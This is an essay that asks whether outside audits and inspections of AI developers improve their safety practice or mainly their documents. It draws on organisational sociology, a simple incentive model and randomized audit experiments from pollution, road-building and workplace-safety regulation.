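# Does external scrutiny improve AI safety practice, or mainly its paperwork?

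## What external scrutiny is and what would count as real change

External scrutiny of artificial intelligence (AI) is any examination of an organisation's AI systems or conduct by people outside it. The organisation may be a company that builds AI models, or a public agency that uses software to grade exams or sort visa applications. The outsiders may be specialist testing groups, hired auditors, regulators, academics or journalists. Some are invited, some are there because a law requires it, and some act against the organisation's wishes. Outside checks are long established in finance, aviation and food safety, but they are recent in AI and the rules are still forming. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the companies that train the most capable models, as the law firm Skadden reported in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

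Outsiders can't easily see what such checks achieve. Suppose a tester tells a developer that its new model will help plan a cyberattack if the user poses as a security student. Some months later, the developer releases its next model with a safety report that has grown from 60 pages to 110, including a new section on cyber misuse and a line thanking the tester. Engineers may have retrained the model so that the trick no longer works. They may have blocked only the wording the tester used. Or the developer may have changed nothing except the report. Someone who has only the report often can't tell which of these happened.

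### Developers and their documents

Many of the cases concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Definitions of the frontier differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the law behind the new audits, instead includes models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The two definitions may not cover the same companies, since a developer could come close to the best performance with less computing.

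A safety framework is a frontier developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, it might define a level of ability to help make a biological weapon and list the safeguards the company will add once a model reaches that level. In Illinois, the framework must cover "catastrophic risk", which means the risk of a single incident in which weapons assistance, autonomous crime or a model's escape from control kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a particular model, describing the tests it ran, the model's risks and the safeguards it put in place.

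A third-party evaluation measures what a system can do or tends to do. It may have no pass mark. For example, a model may be scored on how many of a hundred hacking exercises it solves, with readers left to interpret the score themselves. In an external audit, auditors compare an organisation's claims, systems or conduct with a stated standard and judge whether they match.

### Who examines whom, and on what terms

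In an invited evaluation, the developer asks an outside group to test a model, usually in the last weeks before release, under a contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer or the evaluator's own donors may pay for the work, or taxpayers may if a state body such as the UK AI Security Institute does the testing. The developer gets the full result and decides what to put in the system card, which is most of what everyone else sees, though some evaluators publish their own reports. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators in this position as dependent on the company's goodwill.

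A company can also commission an audit against a standard. It then chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether anyone else reads the report. Facebook hired the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, and the report came out in 2018. Much commissioned work is never published. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) notes that Luminos.Law, a law firm that audits AI systems, advertises its service as "privileged and confidential".

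The vocabulary is confusing. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract "internal", even one from a separate firm, and reserve "external" for people with no contract. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, point out that by convention, tests by journalists and academics don't count as audits, however much they uncover. It is simpler to let "external" mean outside the organisation, and to treat who pays as a separate question.

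When a law requires an audit, the company may still choose and pay the auditor. New York City has an older rule like this for hiring software, and Illinois now has one for frontier models. From January 1, 2028, every large frontier developer in Illinois's law must hire an independent auditor once a year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may read unredacted material and must report on whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations, and the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to two state offices. However, developers write much of the standard themselves. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights explains in *Show Your Work* (2026) that auditors will check companies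 against their own frameworks. A vague framework is presumably easier to satisfy than a precise one.

In an uninvited test, a newspaper, university group or campaigning organisation picks the target, pays for the work out of grants, donations or its own budget, and publishes what it finds. The public may learn of a fault on the same day as the company. Working independently of the company limits these testers' access, so they generally have to use the public product. They also risk retaliation and attacks on their methods once they publish.

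Government inspection offers the deepest access, at least in law. *Article 92* of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, lets the EU's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when it has too little information to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. A company that refuses access faces a fine. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the computers that host it, and anything else the company's own employees can reach. Inspectors may require the company to switch off logging that would record what they do. The Commission appoints any outside experts, who are paid with public money. The findings go to the Commission, which must protect business secrets, so the public may see little before a formal decision. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the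 market while it investigates.

The UK institute's testing belongs with the invited evaluations, even though a government runs it, as long as the developer is free to decline.

### Four steps from a document to less harm

An organisation can respond to any of these examiners in several ways, and it helps to arrange them as a ladder:

1. Documents change: someone writes a new policy, report or notice, or revises an old one.
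2. Procedures change: staff test, review or approve systems differently.
3. The system or its use changes: engineers retrain or restrict it, or managers limit or withdraw it.
4. Harm falls: fewer people suffer the injury, loss or unfair decision that caused the concern.

Environmental regulators have long had to make similar distinctions. An OECD report on enforcement in ten countries separates better behaviour by regulated firms, an "intermediate outcome", from better environmental conditions, the "final outcome". Susan Dudley, a scholar of regulation, likewise treats changes in behaviour, in people's exposure to pollution and in health as separate steps in a causal chain. For example, a river can stay dirty even if a factory installs a filter, because another plant upstream is still polluting it.

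The first kind of change is to documents, such as when a developer adds a passage about outside testing to a system card. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessors in its reports without naming them, and Brundage and colleagues find that outsiders typically cannot tell how rigorous the assessors' work was. Such a passage may describe a new testing routine, or it may be the developer's entire response, since one person can write it in an afternoon while colleagues test models exactly as before.

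Face recognition testing is an example of changed procedure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tests face recognition software from many vendors. Raji and colleagues write that this test did not measure differences between demographic groups before 2019, and that the change came after Gender Shades, an uninvited audit that compared commercial products by skin type and gender. The procedure that changed belonged to a public tester, not to the companies. Better measurement gives buyers information they lacked, but it doesn't reduce mistakes until someone retrains the software or a buyer decides not to buy it.

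A test can lead directly to changes in a system. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety issues in models before release, and that the developers then addressed them. Scrutiny can also change whether a system is used, even if the software stays the same. The UK Home Office stopped using an algorithm that sorted visa applications after a challenge by Foxglove, a non-profit legal group. Whether either kind of change reduces harm depends on what happens next. A fix may close the route that testers reported but leave attackers another one. Officials who stop using a sorting algorithm still have to decide the applications, and could turn down the same people by hand.

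To show that harm fell in the visa case, somebody would have to count wrongful refusals before and after, and rule out other reasons for the difference. That would be laborious but possible. It mostly isn't possible for the dangers in a frontier safety framework, because catastrophes on the Illinois scale are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence that last year's fix helped. For those dangers, the best available evidence is probably a change to the system, together with tests that stand in for the harm.

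A developer may fix a fault without publishing anything about it, sometimes for a good reason, since a precise description of a weakness can help an attacker. So a missing document is weak evidence that nobody acted.

### What paperwork is good for

The lowest step still has value because an auditor needs a claim to check. Brundage and colleagues compare system cards to financial statements, which a company prepares and an independent reviewer then examines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that regulators also depend on company disclosures, since the AI Office cannot judge whether companies are meeting their obligations without reliable information from them.

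A statement published for public relations can also become a legal duty. The Illinois General Assembly required large developers to comply with their own frameworks and barred them from making materially false or misleading statements about that compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also required machine-readable summaries of risk assessments, expressly to make checking easier. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois audits as part of a wider shift among regulators, from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to demonstrate that their processes work.

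Writing a rule down also has more mundane effects. Before a company can promise to hold back any model above a certain level of hacking skill, someone has to decide what the level is, who measures it and who can stop the launch. An employee who later argues for a delay can cite the rule. The company may still break the rule, but it is hard for a large organisation to follow a rule that nobody has stated. The danger, familiar from financial auditing, is that staff start working to meet the written requirements and lose sight of the risk they were meant to address.

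### The two answers

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) argues that scrutiny improves practice. Auditors can catch dangerous systems before release, and catching even some of them lowers the risk. A company that expects an audit may also take more care beforehand. Brundage and colleagues add that insiders are prone to groupthink and face pressure to approve a model in time for its launch, while outsiders who work with several companies can carry good methods from one to another. Some of these writers evaluate AI for a living, so they have a stake in the answer. Apollo Research does list ways its plan could fail, including false confidence and developers who tune their systems to the audit, and it holds that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them.

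If this answer is right, adverse findings should lead to specific changes, and a second tester who asks different questions should find the fault reduced. Companies should sometimes delay a launch or withdraw a feature in response. Organisations under examination should improve more than similar ones that nobody examined. Some of the improvement should come before the auditors arrive, so it is easy to miss in a comparison that starts with their report.

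The other answer is that scrutiny mainly improves the paperwork. Rewriting a report costs far less than retraining a model, and the company often picks the examiner, sets the scope and controls publication. Researchers who study organisations use the term decoupling for a lasting gap between displayed rules and actual work, and symbolic compliance for adopting structures that appear to follow a rule without serving its purpose. A company can even use an audit to deflect criticism. Raji and colleagues cite Clearview AI, a face recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups, measured by a civil liberties organisation's method. That claim did not address the legal challenges over how Clearview had collected its pictures of faces. Critics call this audit washing, which means using a weak or narrow audit to suggest more safety or fairness than it shows.

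If external scrutiny mainly improves paperwork, we would expect documents to grow without giving outsiders much more to check. Improvements would show up on the exact items tested and fade when a tester changes the question. We would also expect companies to prefer narrow audits, adverse findings to rarely reach the public, and commitments to loosen around the time they become burdensome.

Documents would get longer under either answer, so the 110 pages in the example can't show which is right. Both answers could also be true of the same company. A developer might fix whatever its engineers can patch in a week and write careful paragraphs about the rest. A count of fixes would then overstate its improvement unless somebody also recorded how much time and money each fix took.

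## Why an organisation may answer an auditor with paperwork

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Meyer and Rowan asked why modern organisations had such elaborate departments, policies and procedures when researchers kept finding that staff ignored many of them. The standard explanation was that formal rules help a large organisation coordinate its work. Meyer and Rowan added that rules also bring legitimacy. A safety department and No Smoking signs make an employer look responsible to insurers, courts and investors, and help protect it from a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces the signs.

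Such general rules may not fit the work at hand, as when a standard curriculum doesn't suit the children in a particular class. A school would teach badly if it enforced every rule, but it would lose support if it openly dropped them. Many organisations therefore keep the rules officially without making the daily work follow them, which is called decoupling. Managers delegate the work to professionals and don't check it too closely. Goals become vague. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information about cure rates. Inspections could expose the gap between the rules and the work, so organisations keep them to a minimum or turn them into a ceremony. Outsiders often go along with this, since an accrediting agency can avoid trouble by taking credentials at face value.

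An auditor who finds that practice doesn't match policy hasn't necessarily found dishonesty. Meyer and Rowan thought that committed staff often make things work informally behind the official structure, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where nobody coordinated the response across the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned.

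Meyer and Rowan placed organisations on a continuum. At one end, buyers can easily judge the output, as with cars, and work closely follows the formal rules. At the other end are organisations like schools, whose results are hard to appraise and which depend on people's confidence in them to survive. A frontier AI developer seems to belong at both ends. Customers notice within minutes if a coding model writes broken code, but they can't tell whether the safeguards would stop someone from building a biological weapon. If the theory is right, we should expect developers to control speed and reliability tightly, and to control whatever their safety frameworks cover more loosely. We should also expect rival companies' frameworks to look alike even where their testing differs a lot, and their reports to cover what the company did (ran the test, consulted the experts) more than how well the safeguards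 held. The theory is less useful for explaining a company whose own engineers fear the risk, because it mostly treats the demand for rules as coming from outside.

### Work that leaves a record

In *The Audit Society* (1999, first published in 1997), Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, traced the rise of auditing to political demands for accountability and argued that audits often can't deliver what people expect of them. An auditor can't sit in every classroom or watch every operation, so auditors check that the organisation has a system for controlling quality and that the system leaves records. The organisation must therefore first make its work auditable by adding forms, targets and sign-offs. Power argued that this changes the work, because audits bring their own values with them and staff come to organise what they do around what can be checked.

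Suppose a safety engineer has a week to test a new model. She can improvise, trying to talk it into misbehaving and following up whatever looks odd, or she can run a standard set of 500 questions, which produces a score, a date and a log file. The standard test is far easier to audit. If Power is right, a company that expects auditors will move hours from improvised testing to standard tests, even if improvising finds more faults. This would be a real change of procedure, but it could leave the model less safe.

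Power has since acknowledged weaknesses in the book. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses three criticisms: that it was too centred on Britain, that it lacked a mechanism to explain why the effects persist, and that it sampled on the dependent variable, meaning it chose cases because they showed the outcome in question. The last criticism matters most for AI, because a collection of audits that turned into ritual can show that this happens but not how often. Power also allows, in *Modelling the Microfoundations of the Audit Society*, that an audit trail may add value.

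A company can also follow its rules faithfully without achieving their purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish a gap between policy and practice, where people don't do what the policy says, from a gap between means and ends, where they do it but it doesn't serve the purpose. Bromley and Powell argue that the gap between means and ends has become the more common and more consequential, as demands for transparency push organisations to bring practice into line with policy. They expect this gap to make organisations more complex, keep them in permanent reform and draw resources away from their main goals.

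For example, a framework might require the company to add safeguards once a model can answer a certain set of questions about growing viruses. Staff test every model on the questions, honestly and on time, and every model scores below the threshold. But if the scores don't track whether a novice could grow a virus with the model's help, the company can comply perfectly and still know very little about the danger. An auditor who checks the company against its own framework, as auditors in Illinois will, would have no deviation to report. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) similarly argues that researchers studying corporate social responsibility need to move from asking whether companies carry out their programmes to asking how the programmes affect the environment and society.

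### When courts accept the symbol

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, found that outsiders can fail to notice when compliance is symbolic and, worse, can turn symbolic compliance into the legal standard. Her main case was the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but left much unclear about what employers had to do. Employers responded with equal opportunity offices, anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures, which spread until every respectable firm seemed to have them. Lawyers then told their clients that these structures would protect them in court, and argued the same to judges. Edelman called the result legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law regulates come to shape its content.

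Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Law students with at least 100 hours of training read each opinion and recorded how the judge had treated 45 types of structure. A judge counted as deferring if the opinion used a structure as a sign of non-discrimination without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it didn't. Deference became more common over time. In the district courts, which hear cases first, it occurred in 20 to 30 per cent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 per cent by 1999. In the appeal courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 per cent by the mid-1990s.

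*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes the case of a woman who said that her supervisor had harassed her. Under her employer's complaints procedure, she had to complain first to that supervisor, and the procedure didn't promise protection from retaliation. The court acknowledged the first defect but still ruled for the employer, observing that "any reasonable policy will do". In another case, an appeal court held it against a man that he hadn't used the company's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him that using it would be "useless".

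Krieger and colleagues found that an employee's odds of winning anything were about two-thirds lower for each structure that a judge deferred to without examining it, after controlling for the type of case, the kind of plaintiff and the judge's politics. That drop was almost as large as when a judge examined a structure and found it adequate. When judges did examine structures, they found nearly half of them inadequate, and employees did far better in those cases. Nobody knows whether the unexamined structures were better or worse than the examined ones.

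The study can't establish that deference caused the verdicts. A judge who had already decided for the employer might have cited the policy to justify the result. Krieger and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this explains everything. The link between deference and the verdicts was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees, and it held in a type of ruling in which judges may not draw inferences in the employer's favour. This evidence is suggestive, and even if the judges decided first, employers would still learn from a run of such opinions that a policy on paper is good protection.

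An AI company could benefit in the same way. After an accident, it could show a judge its safety framework, its review board and a statement from an outside auditor. If most large developers had all three, judges might begin to treat them as reasonable care, whatever they had achieved. Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when they had to rule on things they couldn't observe, such as an employer's motives, and the adequacy of a model's safeguards is also hard for a judge to observe. But a regulator with technical staff and access to the model, such as the EU's AI Office, is better placed to check whether the documents match what the company does, though it may not do so routinely.

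### A model of practice and presentation

Economists can reach a similar result without mentioning legitimacy. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If pay depends on the measured tasks, workers put less effort into the rest, as when a teacher whose bonus depends on exam results stops teaching anything that isn't in the exam. The model below follows that style, using made-up numbers that keep the arithmetic easy.

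A company divides its effort between practice, r, and presentation, p. Practice might be retraining a model, and presentation might be a longer chapter about safety in the system card. The auditor can't observe the two separately and sees only a combined score:

s = r + d·p

The number d is how far presentation passes for practice. At d = 1 the auditor can't tell good writing from good work, and at d = 0 the writing earns nothing. Each point of score is worth w to the company, perhaps in sales or in freedom from lawsuits. The company chooses r and p to maximise

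w·s − r²/2 − k·p²/2 − c·r·p

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort is harder to supply than the one before. A value of k below 1 makes presentation easier than practice. When c is above zero, the last term means that effort on one makes effort on the other harder, as happens when the same five engineers have to do both.

At the company's best choice, a little more of either effort must bring in exactly what it costs. Taking the derivative of the expression with respect to r, then with respect to p, and setting each to zero gives the first-order conditions:

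w − r − c·p = 0

w·d − k·p − c·r = 0

Solving the pair gives

r = w(k − c·d) / (k − c²)

p = w(d − c) / (k − c²)

This is the company's best choice if k is larger than c² and neither answer is negative. With k = 0.5 and c = 0.4, both denominators are 0.34.

| Auditor | Stakes w | d | Practice r | Presentation p | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 1 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Middling | 1 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 1.26 |
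| Easily impressed | 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 1.76 | 2.06 |
| Easily impressed, higher stakes | 2 | 1 | 0.59 | 3.53 | 4.12 |

The company does less than a third as much real work under the easily impressed auditor and gets twice the score. More generally, whenever c is positive and d lies between c and k/c, increasing d lowers practice and raises the score. Someone who compared two companies' scores without knowing how discerning each auditor was could easily rank them in the wrong order.

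The obvious response is to raise the stakes with bigger fines or bigger contracts. But w multiplies both formulas, so it cancels out of their ratio:

p/r = (d − c) / (k − c·d)

With d = 1, the company puts six units into presentation for every unit of practice, whatever the stakes. Doubling w therefore doubles practice, but it doubles presentation too. To bring practice up to 1 with the easily impressed auditor, w would have to rise to 3.4, and the company would also put 6 units into presentation. The discerning auditor gets the same practice at w = 1 with no presentation. An auditor doesn't have to be perfectly discerning to get this result. At d = 0.4, the gain from the first bit of presentation is exactly cancelled by the extra burden it adds to practice, so the company doesn't bother with it.

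The company would prefer the easily impressed auditor to the discerning one, because after subtracting its costs it is left with about 1.03 under the first and 0.50 under the second. If it can choose, and if customers and regulators treat both auditors' scores alike, it has a good reason to choose the easily impressed one. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed who chose and paid pollution auditors in order to weaken this incentive.

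The model assumes that the company knows exactly how gullible its auditor is, that nobody ever exposes the company later, and that its staff don't care about safety for its own sake. Each assumption makes presentation more attractive to the company, so real companies may behave better than the table suggests. The model also assumes that writing things down never helps anyone do the work, and the best argument against the paperwork theory is that it sometimes does.

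### How rules adopted for show can become real

In the model, c is positive, meaning that writing takes time from the work. But some documents save time. For example, a written limit on hacking skill saves engineers from arguing it out again before every launch. If writing makes the work easier, c is negative. With c = −0.4 and everything else as before, the company does 2.65 units of practice under the easily impressed auditor and 1.94 under the discerning one. Rewarding presentation now improves practice, which reverses the worrying result. Even if auditors gave no credit for documents, the company would still write some because they make the work easier.

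Much depends on whether the documents are useful to the people who have to follow them. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) reports a German-led study of this question at an AI start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. The company was already certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers the organisation's processes but doesn't specify what any particular product must do, so the gap that Meyer and Rowan described can still arise. The researchers drew 14 requirements from the EU's AI Act and held a workshop in which developers compared them with their current work, suggested ways to meet them and ranked the suggestions.

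The developers gave priority to requirements that served users or helped their own work. Some requirements matched what they already did. They saw requirements that exist mainly for verification as box-ticking. Auditors most need the records made for verification, but engineers may fill these in with the least care. The study covered one small company whose products weren't in the Act's high-risk category, and colleagues may have been polite because the lead researcher was also the company's governance officer. Still, the result suggests that c varies within a company. For example, a threshold that settles arguments may help the work, but repeating it on a form for the file may only take up time.

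An organisation can also come to follow rules it adopted for show because of the people it hires to administer them. Tilcsik (2010), in *From Ritual to Reality*, studied a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a more formal budgeting system largely for appearances and went on allocating money much as before. To maintain the system, the agency needed staff who understood it, and the people it hired believed in it. As they gained numbers and influence, practice moved towards the policy. The same could happen at an AI company that appoints a safety team to reassure outsiders, because the team would expect colleagues to follow the safety framework and complain when they didn't.

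*The Myth Incarnate* (Hallett, 2010) describes an American elementary school where teachers had long worked with little interference, whatever the official policy on accountability. A new principal began to enforce the policy in classrooms, which caused turmoil and open conflict. A rule that has gone unenforced for years may no longer suit the work by the time someone enforces it.

Published promises also let outsiders hold an organisation to its word. A journalist can compare a company's conduct with its own statements, and hypocrisy is easier to prove than recklessness. Legislators can make the promises binding, as Illinois did when it required large developers to follow their own frameworks.

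These cases have the same weakness critics found in Power's book. Researchers wrote about the agency and the school because practice there had moved towards policy, so the studies don't show how often this happens. Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) offers better evidence because it uses a large sample of American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act to examine when a commitment to self-regulation led to better compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were much less likely to follow through.

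Surveillance and threats often come from the same agency, which creates a tension. One interpretation is that regular inspection keeps a willing company to its commitments, while a company that signs up to escape a penalty loses interest once the danger has passed. Frontier developers have met about half of these conditions. They made their early commitments without facing a specific penalty, but close inspection is only now starting, and the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. The finding about poor compliers is discouraging, because those are the companies a regulator most wants to change. The results may not fully carry over to AI, however, because chimney emissions are easier to measure than protection against a rare catastrophe.

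The employment cases suggest which rules to prefer. Krieger and colleagues cite research showing that targets and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities increased their numbers among managers when the organisation had to answer for the result, while diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little. Someone can check a target by counting the managers at the end of the year. A safety framework could be checked in the same way if it named a test, a score, an outside tester and the person who must stop the release, but not if it only promised appropriate measures. However, the company that wrote the framework can usually revise even a precise rule, which it can't do with the Clean Air Act.

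## What experiments in other fields show about audits

Researchers have run almost no randomised experiments on AI audits, so the best evidence about cause and effect comes from studies of factories, village roads and workplaces. The way audit targets are chosen can distort the results. A company that invites auditors in may already be more careful than its rivals, and a company that inspectors visit after an accident may already be more dangerous. Comparing either with other companies would mix up the effect of the audit with the reason for it. Choosing targets by lottery avoids this, because the audited and unaudited groups should then differ, on average, only in whether they were audited.

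### When the polluter hires the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, a 1996 court order requires many highly polluting plants to hire an environmental auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors must recertify every two years, can't audit the same plant more than three years running, and can lose their certificate for a false report. But the plant chooses and pays the auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use. Industry went to court to have the audits scrapped, arguing that the regulator didn't follow them up, but lost.

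Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. For two years, the researchers assigned each of those plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements, called back-checks, were meant to catch false reports. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, engineers back-checked a sample of those plants too, without warning the auditors.

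The ordinary audits were badly wrong. For the soot and dust in boiler smoke, auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit, but the back-checks put 59 per cent above it. Some 73 per cent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to pass, the back-checks would have clustered there too. The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the engineers found, probably because it was cheaper to write down a figure that just passed than to measure how clean a plant really was.

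Across all pollutants, ordinary auditors falsely passed about 29 per cent of readings, and the reform cut these false passes by around 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the reformed plants, so the result can't come only from better auditors signing up. Some false reporting continued. Auditors at reformed plants still reported 39 per cent of soot and dust readings as just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

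The plants with reformed audits also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audit visits. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) For one common water pollutant, a difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, when the legal limit is 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also influenced the average. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, although they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

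Duflo and colleagues explain the pattern by the regulator's behaviour. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. An honest audit was therefore a serious threat only to the worst polluters.

In the audit reports, the share of readings within the limit was 15 percentage points lower at the reformed plants, even though those plants were cleaner. Someone who had seen only the reports would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the reform. The incentive model in the previous section allowed for this kind of reversal, where a less discerning auditor gives a higher score to worse work. Likewise, an AI developer whose system cards list more faults than a rival's may have the safer models.

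### Audits that changed the work

The Gujarat reform made existing audits more honest. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested whether people behave differently when they know an audit is coming. The experiment covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with government money. A village normally had about a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. In 283 of the villages, all in districts picked by lottery, officials learned before building started that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting.

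Olken measured the missing money independently of the auditors. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, while surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Some material is lost even without corruption, such as sand that blows off a truck, so the team also built four short test roads to estimate normal losses. The missing money was the difference between the village's reported cost and the engineers' estimate.

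About 28 per cent of road spending was missing in ordinary villages, compared with 19 per cent in villages expecting an audit. Olken puts the overall reduction in missing spending at about eight percentage points. In one version of the analysis, the fall for roads alone was under five points and could have been due to chance. The villages seem to have put more materials and labour into the roads rather than tidied up their accounts, though the figures for this aren't statistically significant either.

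The engineers measured the roads before the final audits. A few villages had already had an interim audit, but the effect there was no different. The threat of an audit was apparently enough to produce the benefit, so a study that compared villages before and after the auditors' visit would have missed most of it.

The auditors found at least one problem in 90 per cent of villages, but the problems were mostly procedural. Half the villages hadn't kept the daily spending ledger properly, and 38 per cent hadn't followed the rules for tendering. Such findings could rarely have supported a prosecution. Poor paperwork was still a reasonable warning sign of theft, though not proof of it. Where the auditors' administrative score was one standard deviation better, missing spending was 5.5 percentage points lower.

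Auditors checked the accounts and the road, but not who got the jobs. In the audited villages, relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on it; the average for all households was 30 per cent. Olken suspects that officials replaced some theft with favouritism, but can't rule out that they hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard. Similarly, a developer that expects an audit of biological risks might take staff away from work the audit won't cover.

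Olken also tested public scrutiny. In some villages, the team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials had to account for the money. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but the total amount missing hardly changed. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, while missing materials did not. This is probably because workers came to defend their own pay, whereas no single villager lost much from a thin layer of gravel. If so, public complaints should work better against software that rejects job applicants than against weak safeguards on biological weapons, because a rejected applicant has a personal reason to complain.

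A California study gives better evidence that inspection reduces harm to people. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 firms in dangerous industries, picked at random for state inspection, with 409 similar firms. The inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied, and the researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales.

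However, the researchers didn't have the full list from which the inspectors had drawn the names, so they had to find comparison firms themselves, matching them on industry, region and size. The Department of Labor's reviewers therefore treated the study as a well-conducted non-experimental design and rated its causal evidence as moderate.

The researchers measured injuries using workers' compensation claims rather than the injury logs that firms must keep, because an inspection doesn't change a firm's reasons for recording claims. As Levine (2012) explained in testimony to Congress about the study, inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order the firm to improve them, so recorded injuries can go up simply because staff write more of them down. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few of them millions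 of dollars for poor records. Similarly, an AI company that starts to log incidents properly after an audit could look as if it had become more dangerous.

The same researchers later studied a federal inspection programme that used a real lottery, and the effect looked smaller. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, covers 13,251 workplaces. Those chosen by the lottery had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries over about four years. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7 times in 100, so the result falls just short of the usual standard of proof. About a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected, and inspectors visited about a quarter of the others within three years anyway, so the comparison would understate any effect. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023),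 in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection in the programme reduced serious injuries by 9 per cent over five years. Inspections probably prevent injuries, but the estimated benefit varies considerably with the analysis. Johnson and colleagues also estimate that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors to the workplaces where a visit would help most.

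### Good conduct on inspection day

Some improvements last only as long as someone is watching. US counties must keep particle pollution below national limits, but many official monitors run only one day in six to save money. The US Environmental Protection Agency publishes the monitoring schedule before the year begins. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used 13 years of satellite data to see what the air was like on the other five days.

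Near these monitors, the satellite detected 1.6 per cent less particle pollution on monitored days, a small gap about the size of the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap grew to over 7 per cent when a county's recent readings had come close to the limit, and almost vanished when the air had recently been good. It disappeared when a monitor closed, and Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day.

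A county could get this result without any factory breaking the law. Local governments sometimes issue warnings that ask residents to pollute less, and Zou found that they were 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. Such a warning may reduce pollution, but only on the day it is measured. The EPA could have prevented this with a random schedule, but that would have been harder to administer. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General (2025), some monitors still run on a predictable schedule of every three, six or 12 days.

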